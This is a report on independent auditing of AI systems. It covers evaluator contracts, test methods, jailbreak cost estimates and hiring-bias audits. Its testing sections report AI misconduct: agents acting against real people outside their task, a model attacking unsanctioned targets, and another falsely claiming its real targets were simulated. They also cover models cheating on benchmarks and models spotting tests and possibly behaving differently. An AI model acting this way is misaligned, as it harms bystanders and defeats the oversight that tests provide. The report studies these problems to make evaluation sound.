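OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free model use, and never makes payment depend on the results, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). That rule removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results. It would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where a factory did not need to pay extra for a clean reading because it could hire a different auditor the next year.

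Some evaluators decline payment from the companies they audit. Transluce takes no fee for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Working unpaid removes the pressure that a fee creates, but donors then decide how much auditing takes place. Developers could instead pay a levy into a common pool, and a separate body could use it to hire the auditors. Someone would have to set the auditors' fees, and fees that are too low lead to careless audits. Developers would also have a reason to lobby whoever controls the pool.

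Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating for better access while it writes up the pilot's findings. There is no sign that this will soften its report, but any evaluator in that position has future access to lose, even if it works for free.

The company and the auditor could agree on the next audit before the first one starts, and let the company cancel only for reasons listed in the contract. But the company would then have to keep an auditor who turns out to be incompetent. If a rule instead forced companies to change auditors every few years, each new team would have to spend weeks learning how the company's systems work.

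An evaluator may also hope that a developer will buy it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A rule about fees would not deal with a conflict of that size. A ban on acquisitions for some years after an assessment would, but investors would be less willing to fund evaluators they could not sell. Individuals face a smaller conflict of the same kind when a developer might hire them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a protocol on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which generally make people wait before moving between an auditor and the company it assessed. In a field this small, such a wait can rule out much of the available work.

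### Scope and supervision

Even a well-chosen and properly paid auditor can only report on what the company lets it examine. METR will set its own priorities at OpenAI, but its work will be limited to one training run and an agreed set of materials. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

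Publishing a company's refusals to share evidence places almost no burden on the company and should discourage petty refusals, but it does not get the auditor the evidence. A stronger contract would let the auditor pursue any lead unless the company persuades a neutral referee to block it. The company would have to devote more staff time to the audit and reveal more of its secrets, and the auditor could spend much of a six-week project arguing before the referee.

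On-site supervision can keep employees from talking to auditors. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), companies and evaluators were discussing in October whether lab employees should observe embedded teams. An engineer who thinks a launch is unsafe is unlikely to say so in front of a company observer. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI could have a similar effect. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

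A company worried about theft could instead issue its own laptops and log which files the auditors open, while letting them hold private interviews. The logs would show if someone copied the training code, but not who complained about a manager in an interview. The company would still have to accept some risk, because logs can't stop an engineer from mentioning a secret in conversation. It would have to rely on the auditor's duty of confidentiality, as it already does with its own staff and lawyers.

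### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on embedded evaluators. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who would do some of the work. They set five minimum conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make a reward depend on the findings.
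2. **Several viewpoints.** Companies embed more than one organisation, each with expertise in an important area of risk. Evaluators are free to say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. They publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
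4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies do not sue evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same access as senior employees, including to physical spaces, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

The fourth condition is currently the hardest to meet. An evaluator funded by donations doesn't lose its income when it annoys a company, but it can lose its access, and without access it has little to offer its donors. Neither a common pool nor a legal right of access exists yet for frontier models.

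The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's own standard, as an example of how to turn such conditions into fixed terms. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Early adopters include METR, for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce, for a mental health evaluation. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document its working conditions at OpenAI. If evaluators all describe their conditions against the same list, readers can easily see, for example, that one could interview staff and another could not. A company can still offer poor terms, but hiding them becomes harder. The signatories say that far more work is needed, and that embedding should not replace wider access for independent researchers.

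### September's promises and November's terms

The letter followed a week of promises from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to the Reuters report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. OpenAI then published seven principles for outside assessors. One of them, described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), is that the company should have time to fix what assessors find before publication.

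On 13 October, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to the summary in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

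The companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

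Anthropic announced METR's embedded team two days later. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce followed on 16 November. The table below compares the chief executives' promises and the letter's requests with the terms that OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce have disclosed.

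| Point | September promise or condition | OpenAI's terms in November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" (Altman) | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment; Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's |
| Talking to staff | Candid and one to one (letter) | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before talking to others |
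| Conclusions | "Editorial independence" (OpenAI) | Transluce has editorial control of its report, but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What staff say | Open publication, subject to limited redaction (letter) | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Redaction | Time-limited and on five grounds (letter) | OpenAI may request cuts of intellectual property and other non-public information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable (Apollo's terms) |
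| Access to the board | Prompt and unfiltered (letter) | Transluce can go directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings |

OpenAI kept its promises best on conclusions and on access to the board. The assessors' access to staff and internal records falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to staff shows evaluators what they are missing. An evaluator limited to an agreed list of documents won't learn about those that nobody thought to include.

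Apollo's staff have since complained. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo can't say much about OpenAI's models in general, and researchers at Nightingale think it may be unable to reach any definitive result.

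OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Altman did not promise a pilot, though starting with one is reasonable when nobody has done this before. The lack of an agreed standard also doesn't explain why the assessors can't read Slack.

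OpenAI's terms have nevertheless improved a good deal in a year. In contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors needed written approval before publishing anything. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract were confidential, so assessors could not freely explain how the contract had restricted their work. Apollo Research now has an explicit right to describe the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the deal.

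The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most troubling of the new terms. Transluce can access at least one internal model. If it found that this model deceived users far more often than the released models did, only the board's committee would find out, not the public. OpenAI could reasonably want to keep an unannounced model secret for a few months, but a ban that ended after a fixed period would allow for that.

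Unlike the other three assignments, Goodfire's is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to make training safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, but it is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to an audit.

### Trade secrets and redaction

The companies have good reasons to want some control over publication. An embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models, which companies spend billions of dollars working out. METR has a team at Anthropic and is also due to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Even a scrupulous evaluator who knows what worked at one company may find it hard not to hint at it when talking to engineers at the other.

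One proposal in the October talks would bar evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Applying this to whole organisations would waste scarce expertise and prevent comparisons between companies, such as METR's Frontier Risk Report on four developers. Applying it only to individuals would deal with most of the risk, though evaluation organisations would need more staff.

Secrecy can also serve safety. Anthropic described its cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". People who want AI to develop more slowly should take this reason seriously, even though the cuts also protect Anthropic's lead.

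The information a company wants to keep secret is often also evidence about safety. For example, METR was studying how much Anthropic's models speed up Anthropic's own research. A rival would like to know which methods gave the largest gains, and the public needs much the same information to judge how soon AI might improve itself without human help. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still freely state its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

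METR disagreed with Anthropic even though Anthropic had the right to redact. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a judgment that a company with full control over the text would probably have wanted to remove.

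Readers still cannot check METR's reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. A second opinion would be most valuable in such a case, but outside experts cannot give one without seeing the evidence.

Every contract should let the auditor disclose what the company cut from the report, because this places little burden on the company and lets readers know how much they are taking on trust. Disclosure works for deletions but not for rewriting. For a summary of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. METR disclosed this arrangement, but a reader can't tell which words Anthropic changed. Instead of editing a finding it disagrees with, a company could publish a reply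 next to it. The company would then have to accept an occasional mistake in the published report, which is reasonable if it means people can believe the report.

The letter's five grounds for cutting text are narrower than "any non-public information", but one of them is intellectual property, which could cover almost anything about training. Anthropic could probably have justified its November cuts this way. A list of grounds is therefore useful only if the company has to explain what harm publishing each passage would do, and if somebody outside the company can overrule it. That person would need to understand machine learning and keep secrets, and most people who can do both have ties to the industry.

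**Time limits.** The letter's "time-limited redaction process" limits how long a company can spend on its cuts, so it can't delay a report until the findings are out of date. The cuts themselves may not expire. An expiry date would help too, since training methods lose their commercial value as rivals catch up. For example, a contract could release the removed passages after a year unless the company shows that they would still cause harm. Instructions for getting past a safeguard, or for making a pathogen, should stay secret for longer. One of the old OpenAI contract extracts shows how a company can weaken such a rule. It ended confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets, which stayed confidential for as long as they were trade secrets.

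An expiry date also comes too late for anyone who must decide now whether a model is safe to use. They need someone they trust to read the full report straight away. OpenAI's board committee will do this for Transluce's findings, but it is part of the organisation being assessed. A government institute or a second evaluator would be a better choice, although this would add one more place from which the secrets could leak.

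**Time to fix problems.** OpenAI's principle makes sense for a flaw that others could exploit. If an evaluator finds a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards, publishing it before the company fixes the flaw would help attackers. But if the finding is that nobody reads the safety alerts at night, delay mostly spares the company embarrassment. A contract could allow, say, thirty days before publication for exploitable flaws and no delay for other findings.

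Anthropic approves the reports of evaluators it hasn't worked with before, on the grounds that they are still learning how its models work. Newcomers do make mistakes, but they also have the least bargaining power, and a firm that needs a first reference from a famous client is in much the same position as an auditor in Gujarat. Giving the company a right to correct factual errors would deal with the mistakes. Companies can also accept much looser terms than these. According to a contract that Stan mentions and Reuters had seen, laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

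## Testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold

Once evaluators have decided what question to answer and settled their access to the model, they must choose a test, run it and mark the answers. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a precise but misleading score. The most widely agreed guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed in July 2026. It builds on AI 800-2, a more detailed document that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released as a draft in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, AI 800-2 also covers how to analyse and report results, which the Network's guidance mostly leaves out.

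Both documents cover automated evaluations, in which a program or another language model marks the answers. The Network assumes the evaluator will use an existing benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

### Defining what the test measures

Suppose the company behind the school chatbot says the chatbot is good at helping pupils with maths. An evaluator could test it on thousands of downloaded exam questions and find that it answers 95% of them correctly. That would show the chatbot can do a pupil's homework, but a tutor also has to find the pupil's mistake and explain it without giving away the answer. The exam questions have poor construct validity as evidence for the company's claim, because they don't measure what the claim is about.

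To avoid this, the Network tells evaluators to write down why they are testing, exactly what they are measuring, and what their definition leaves out. If an ability has several parts, they should measure each one separately. A chatbot that scored 95% for solving problems and 41% for finding mistakes would average 68%, which would not show that it was a poor tutor.

Automation makes this error more likely. A program can mark an exam answer but not an explanation, so an evaluator who decides early on to automate will tend to test for exam answers. The Network therefore wants evaluators to treat automatic marking as a separate decision, and to check that it doesn't change what they are measuring.

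Testing the model alone may also miss problems in the product. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has written a companion piece on testing whole systems in realistic conditions, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). For the chatbot, the whole system would include the company's filters and its standing instructions to the model.

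### Choosing or rejecting a benchmark

The Network suggests surveying the public benchmarks and reading some of the questions by hand. An evaluator should reject a benchmark that is much too easy or too hard for the models being tested, since they will all get similar scores. Very similar questions are also a problem, because one quirk can affect all the answers. The evaluator also needs something to compare the score with. For example, 10% may be a poor result on a school exam but an excellent one on problems that most specialists can't solve.

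Even a good benchmark is only a sample of the questions someone could have asked. A later NIST report, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider task they represent. NIST estimated the wider accuracy with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty, and tried this method on 22 frontier models and three popular benchmarks. Buyers usually care about the wider task, so a report that gives only the margin of error for the benchmark's own questions will make the result seem more certain than it is.

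Evaluators with little money should first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, as France's evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends in another companion piece. If a school district would accept any chatbot that scores above 60%, and every product on the market scores above 85%, the district can skip the test.

### Fixing the protocol and eliciting capabilities

The protocol is the full procedure for the test, including the wording of the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring rules. The Network says that evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but can sometimes prompt the models differently. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so to find out what each model can do at its best, the evaluator should adapt the prompt. To predict how the chatbot will serve pupils, the evaluator should use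 prompts that read like messages from pupils.

Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, matters most when a low score would reassure people. An evaluator who asks a model one badly worded question about a cyberattack and gets a useless answer has learned very little. The evaluator could give the model clearer instructions or more time to reason, and should record every change and its effect, including changes that did not help.

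Elicitation can also inflate a score. If the evaluator tries fifty prompts and reports the best result on the same questions, the winning prompt may owe its success partly to luck. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. For a benchmark of 200 questions, its rule of thumb would give roughly this split:

- 4 questions for exploring how the model behaves
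- 150 for trying out prompts and settings
- 46 for the final score, which the evaluator does not look at until the tuning is over

A final score of 80% on only 46 questions has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The Network says the number of questions in each set matters more than the percentage split, and an evaluator with a small benchmark may do better to tune on fewer questions and keep more for the final test.

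Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. The 89% is more relevant to misuse, because an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. For a pupil, who will probably ask once and believe the answer, the 20% is more relevant. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by Princeton researchers on the AI 800-2 draft, argues that evaluators should make reliability an objective as well as accuracy.

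### Running the test and checking the grader

The Network recommends starting with small runs to catch bugs before paying for the full test. Evaluators should keep complete logs and record the exact model version, the settings and the name of the company serving the model. Two providers can offer a model under the same name but with different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. A score far below the developer's published result is therefore a reason to investigate before reporting it.

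Evaluators have to read transcripts, because a total score doesn't show why a model failed. The model may have been unable to do the task, refused to try, or given a correct answer in a format the scoring program couldn't read. Models can also get high scores by cheating, for example by searching for the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Another language model can scan thousands of transcripts for signs of cheating, but people need to check a sample of its decisions.

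Automatic graders need the same check. The Network asks evaluators to compare a grader with human judgement on a representative sample, but this works well only when good and bad answers are both common. Suppose teachers mark 200 of the chatbot's replies and find ten harmful ones, while the automatic grader passes all 200. The grader agrees with the teachers 95% of the time but misses every harmful reply. The evaluator should therefore add known harmful replies to the sample and report what share of them the grader catches. If the teachers often disagree with each other, the marking scheme is probably too vague.

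### What 300 clean attempts show

Suppose the evaluator sends the chatbot 300 messages from distressed pupils and gets no harmful answers. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of getting 300 answers without a harmful one would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely. The evaluator can therefore report a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate.

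If *n* independent attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, *p*, satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, *p* is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Attempts with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
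| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The chatbot's true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, since a chatbot that never fails would also give 300 clean answers. But the test can't rule out 10,000 harmful answers in a million conversations, and a popular product could reach a million conversations quickly.

The same arithmetic applies to the claim that the chatbot gives a helpline number at least 98% of the time. A score of 294 out of 300 is 98%, but a chatbot with a true rate of 96% could plausibly get that score by luck. A test of 300 messages supports the claim with 95% confidence only if at most one reply lacks the number.

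These bounds assume that the attempts are independent. If the evaluator wrote 30 messages and sent each one ten times, the ten replies to each message may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the evaluator has only 30 independent attempts, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful answers, that alone raises the bound from 1% to about 1.25%.

The attempts also have to resemble real use, which is much harder to arrange. Adults inventing test messages may write more clearly than a frightened thirteen-year-old, and may not think of slang, other languages or conversations that become troubling after forty friendly messages. The bound does not apply to people deliberately trying to break the safeguards, because they look for inputs that get past them and reuse those inputs.

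### Agents on long tasks

The Network's document leaves out several harder kinds of test, including tests of agents on long tasks, red teaming, and studies of people using the model. An agent is a model that uses software tools and decides its own next steps, sometimes for hours. Each run is expensive, so evaluators usually do only a few, and the results can depend on the tools and the computing budget as much as on the model.

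AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a test of this kind, in which agents attacked a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy. Designers of earlier simulations often planted a weakness for the model to find. AISI reports that Zero Energy has no planted route and that its designers reviewed its security as they might for a real company, so an agent that gets in has found a weakness they did not intend to leave.

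OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts, without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, so the network was probably not easy to break into. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

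GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is enough for a strong conclusion about this network. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. But the conditions were favourable. AISI switched the model's cyber safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and Thesis9 notes that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The test shows that the model can find and exploit a route into a fairly secure network by itself, but not how often the public version would succeed against a company with a security team.

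Testing AI agents can harm people outside the test. In one AISI cyber evaluation, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people unconnected to the task. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its evaluations. AISI restricted internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments.

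An evaluator can avoid this danger by simulating the whole environment. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI used language models to simulate it, so none of the agent's actions reached a real computer. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. However, a simulated server may not respond as a real one would, and the agent may notice the difference.

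### Red teaming the safeguards

In a safeguard test, evaluators leave the model's safeguards on and measure how hard they are to get past. A jailbreak is any method that gets past them.

In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four frontier models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the automated toolkit it used, which sent several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and other serious threats. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one with the toolkit.

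Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area (a universal jailbreak) cost $58, and finding one for cyber requests alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one this way.

Estimating how much money and time a jailbreak takes is more informative than a pass or fail result, because no safeguard is perfect and attackers have limited money and patience. It also lets a regulator compare companies, which is hard when each company compares its new model only with its previous one. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare.

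The prices apply only to FAR.AI's toolkit, though. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, and FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out of the test. It calls its ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A poor result is much stronger evidence than a good one because a single cheap jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail. Public red-teaming events may find attacks that a toolkit misses, but they rarely test every model in the same way.

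Getting past a safeguard doesn't always lead to harm, because the model may answer a dangerous question wrongly or give a correct answer that the person asking can't use.

### People working with and without the model

Human uplift studies compare people who have a model and the internet with people who have only the internet. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the first group does better merely because its members are more talented.

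Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The 77 people in the model group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

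Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). On the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

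Only nine people finished, so the trial could not distinguish a large drop in the completion rate from a rise to more than double. Its result therefore does not prove that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

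*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found a far larger effect on problems that people could solve at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. A policymaker who saw only this study would probably overestimate how much the models of the time helped in a laboratory, where knowing the right answer is only part of the work.

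The laboratory result also soon became outdated. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Many people had instead explained the result by tacit knowledge, meaning skill that comes only from practice. A 2026 model that the researchers examined recommended the correct materials and method, while a mid-2025 model had got both wrong. Uplift studies take months to run and more months to publish, so they usually describe models that people have stopped using. As the researchers' comparison suggests, evaluators could re-run the recorded questions on each new model and run new trials only when the advice has clearly improved.

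### How a bad test shows

Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. Signs of it include a score well below other evaluators' results, many failures that are refusals, and performance that was still rising with more computing power when the evaluator stopped. Zhang and colleagues found another sign in their uplift study. The models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities. The study therefore measured what novices could do with a model, but not what a skilled attacker could do with the same one.

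Leaked questions can inflate a model's score. Benchmarks spread across the internet and end up in training data, so the model can answer from memory. The clearest sign is a drop in the score when the evaluator writes new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Keeping the questions secret prevents most of this. In July 2026 NIST launched a testing programme that uses withheld data, starting with models that handle both images and text, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported. Outsiders can't check the quality of secret questions, but a second evaluator could review them in confidence.

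A benchmark is saturated when strong models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. Two scores of 98% on such a test are very weak evidence that the models are equally capable. Zero Energy was saturated for OpenAI's two newest models in its first published results, since both solved it in every completed run. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete an earlier and much easier range. Evaluators can still get some use out of a saturated test by comparing how long each model takes or what each run costs, or by adding defenders.

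### Models that recognise a test

If the chatbot detects that the evaluator is testing it, even a million test messages without a failure would not show how it responds to pupils.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was looking at. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best, so models released since then can probably do better.

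The researchers asked the models directly, so they measured whether the models can recognise a test rather than how often models think about being tested unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Their records of real use came from public sources, which may differ from a company's private traffic. But evidence from inside models is similar. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied had internal activity that distinguished test prompts from real ones.

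Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one experiment that changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing their written thoughts about being tested, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a transcript that never mentions testing is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

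The most direct response is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes ordinary programming tasks that four models could barely distinguish from AISI's everyday use of a coding tool. When AISI gave models the chance to sabotage safety research, the two models it reports on could recognise the test when asked. Tests of misbehaviour are harder to make realistic than ordinary tasks because they must include an opportunity to misbehave, which can itself look artificial.

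Evaluators can also measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested and publish this next to the main result, as Li and colleagues and the Network both recommend. Readers should then give less weight to good behaviour in a test that the model could easily recognise. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

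A developer's claim that its model behaved badly only because it knew that nothing was real may be wrong. In AISI's July incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 stated that the people it was targeting were simulated, but they were real. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) therefore recommends treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because some models say the same thing when they are working for real users.

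## Auditing a deployed system for discrimination

A hiring tool can do well on every capability test and still reject far more women than men. To check for this, an auditor has to examine the tool's decisions about applicants. The auditor can get those decisions from the employer's records, by submitting made-up applications, or by collecting data from real applicants.

### Records, made-up applications and donated data

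Suppose a retailer uses software to screen résumés. An auditor can use the retailer's records to count how many men and women applied and how many of each the software passed. The records cover real applicants, and the fairness task in Goyal and colleagues' experiment suggested that the auditor doesn't need to see inside the model. But the counts don't show what caused a gap. The women may have had less experience, or the software may mark people down for career breaks. The auditor also relies on the retailer to hand over complete records.

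Auditors can identify causes better by sending matched applications, which differ in only one respect, such as a man's name on one and a woman's on the other. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested human recruiters this way in a 2004 study and found that résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Suppose the auditor sends the retailer 300 pairs of applications. In 245 pairs both applications get the same result, in 40 only the man's passes, and in 15 only the woman's passes. The test for discrimination uses only the 55 pairs with different results. If each of those pairs were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in a thousand tests.

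This is strong evidence that the name matters, but it doesn't show how many real women lose out. The test can also miss indirect discrimination. If the software penalises career breaks, which are more common among women, pairs of résumés without breaks will not reveal it. An outside auditor may also be unable to tell whether the software or a recruiter rejected an application.

Applicants can also donate data, for instance by forwarding their rejection emails or installing a browser extension that records what a job site shows them. This can reveal practices a company has not disclosed. But people who feel wronged are more likely to volunteer, and each of them knows only their own result. An auditor with 200 donated rejections and no count of applicants can't calculate a selection rate.

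The legal risks depend on the auditing method. An auditor with the employer's records normally works under a contract and mainly has to avoid breaching confidentiality. Submitting made-up applications usually breaks a website's terms of use. American researchers who wanted to test job sites with fake profiles feared prosecution under the federal computer-crime law until a federal court in Washington ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that breaking a site's terms is not in itself a crime under that law. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the auditor's accounts, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers. Donated data may include other people's personal details, so the auditor has to comply with privacy law.

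### What New York City requires

The bias audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 rely on records. Since July 2023, the law has barred employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

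The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how to calculate the impact ratio. The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who were selected. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

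If the retailer's software passes 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women, the selection rates are 30% and 22%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73.

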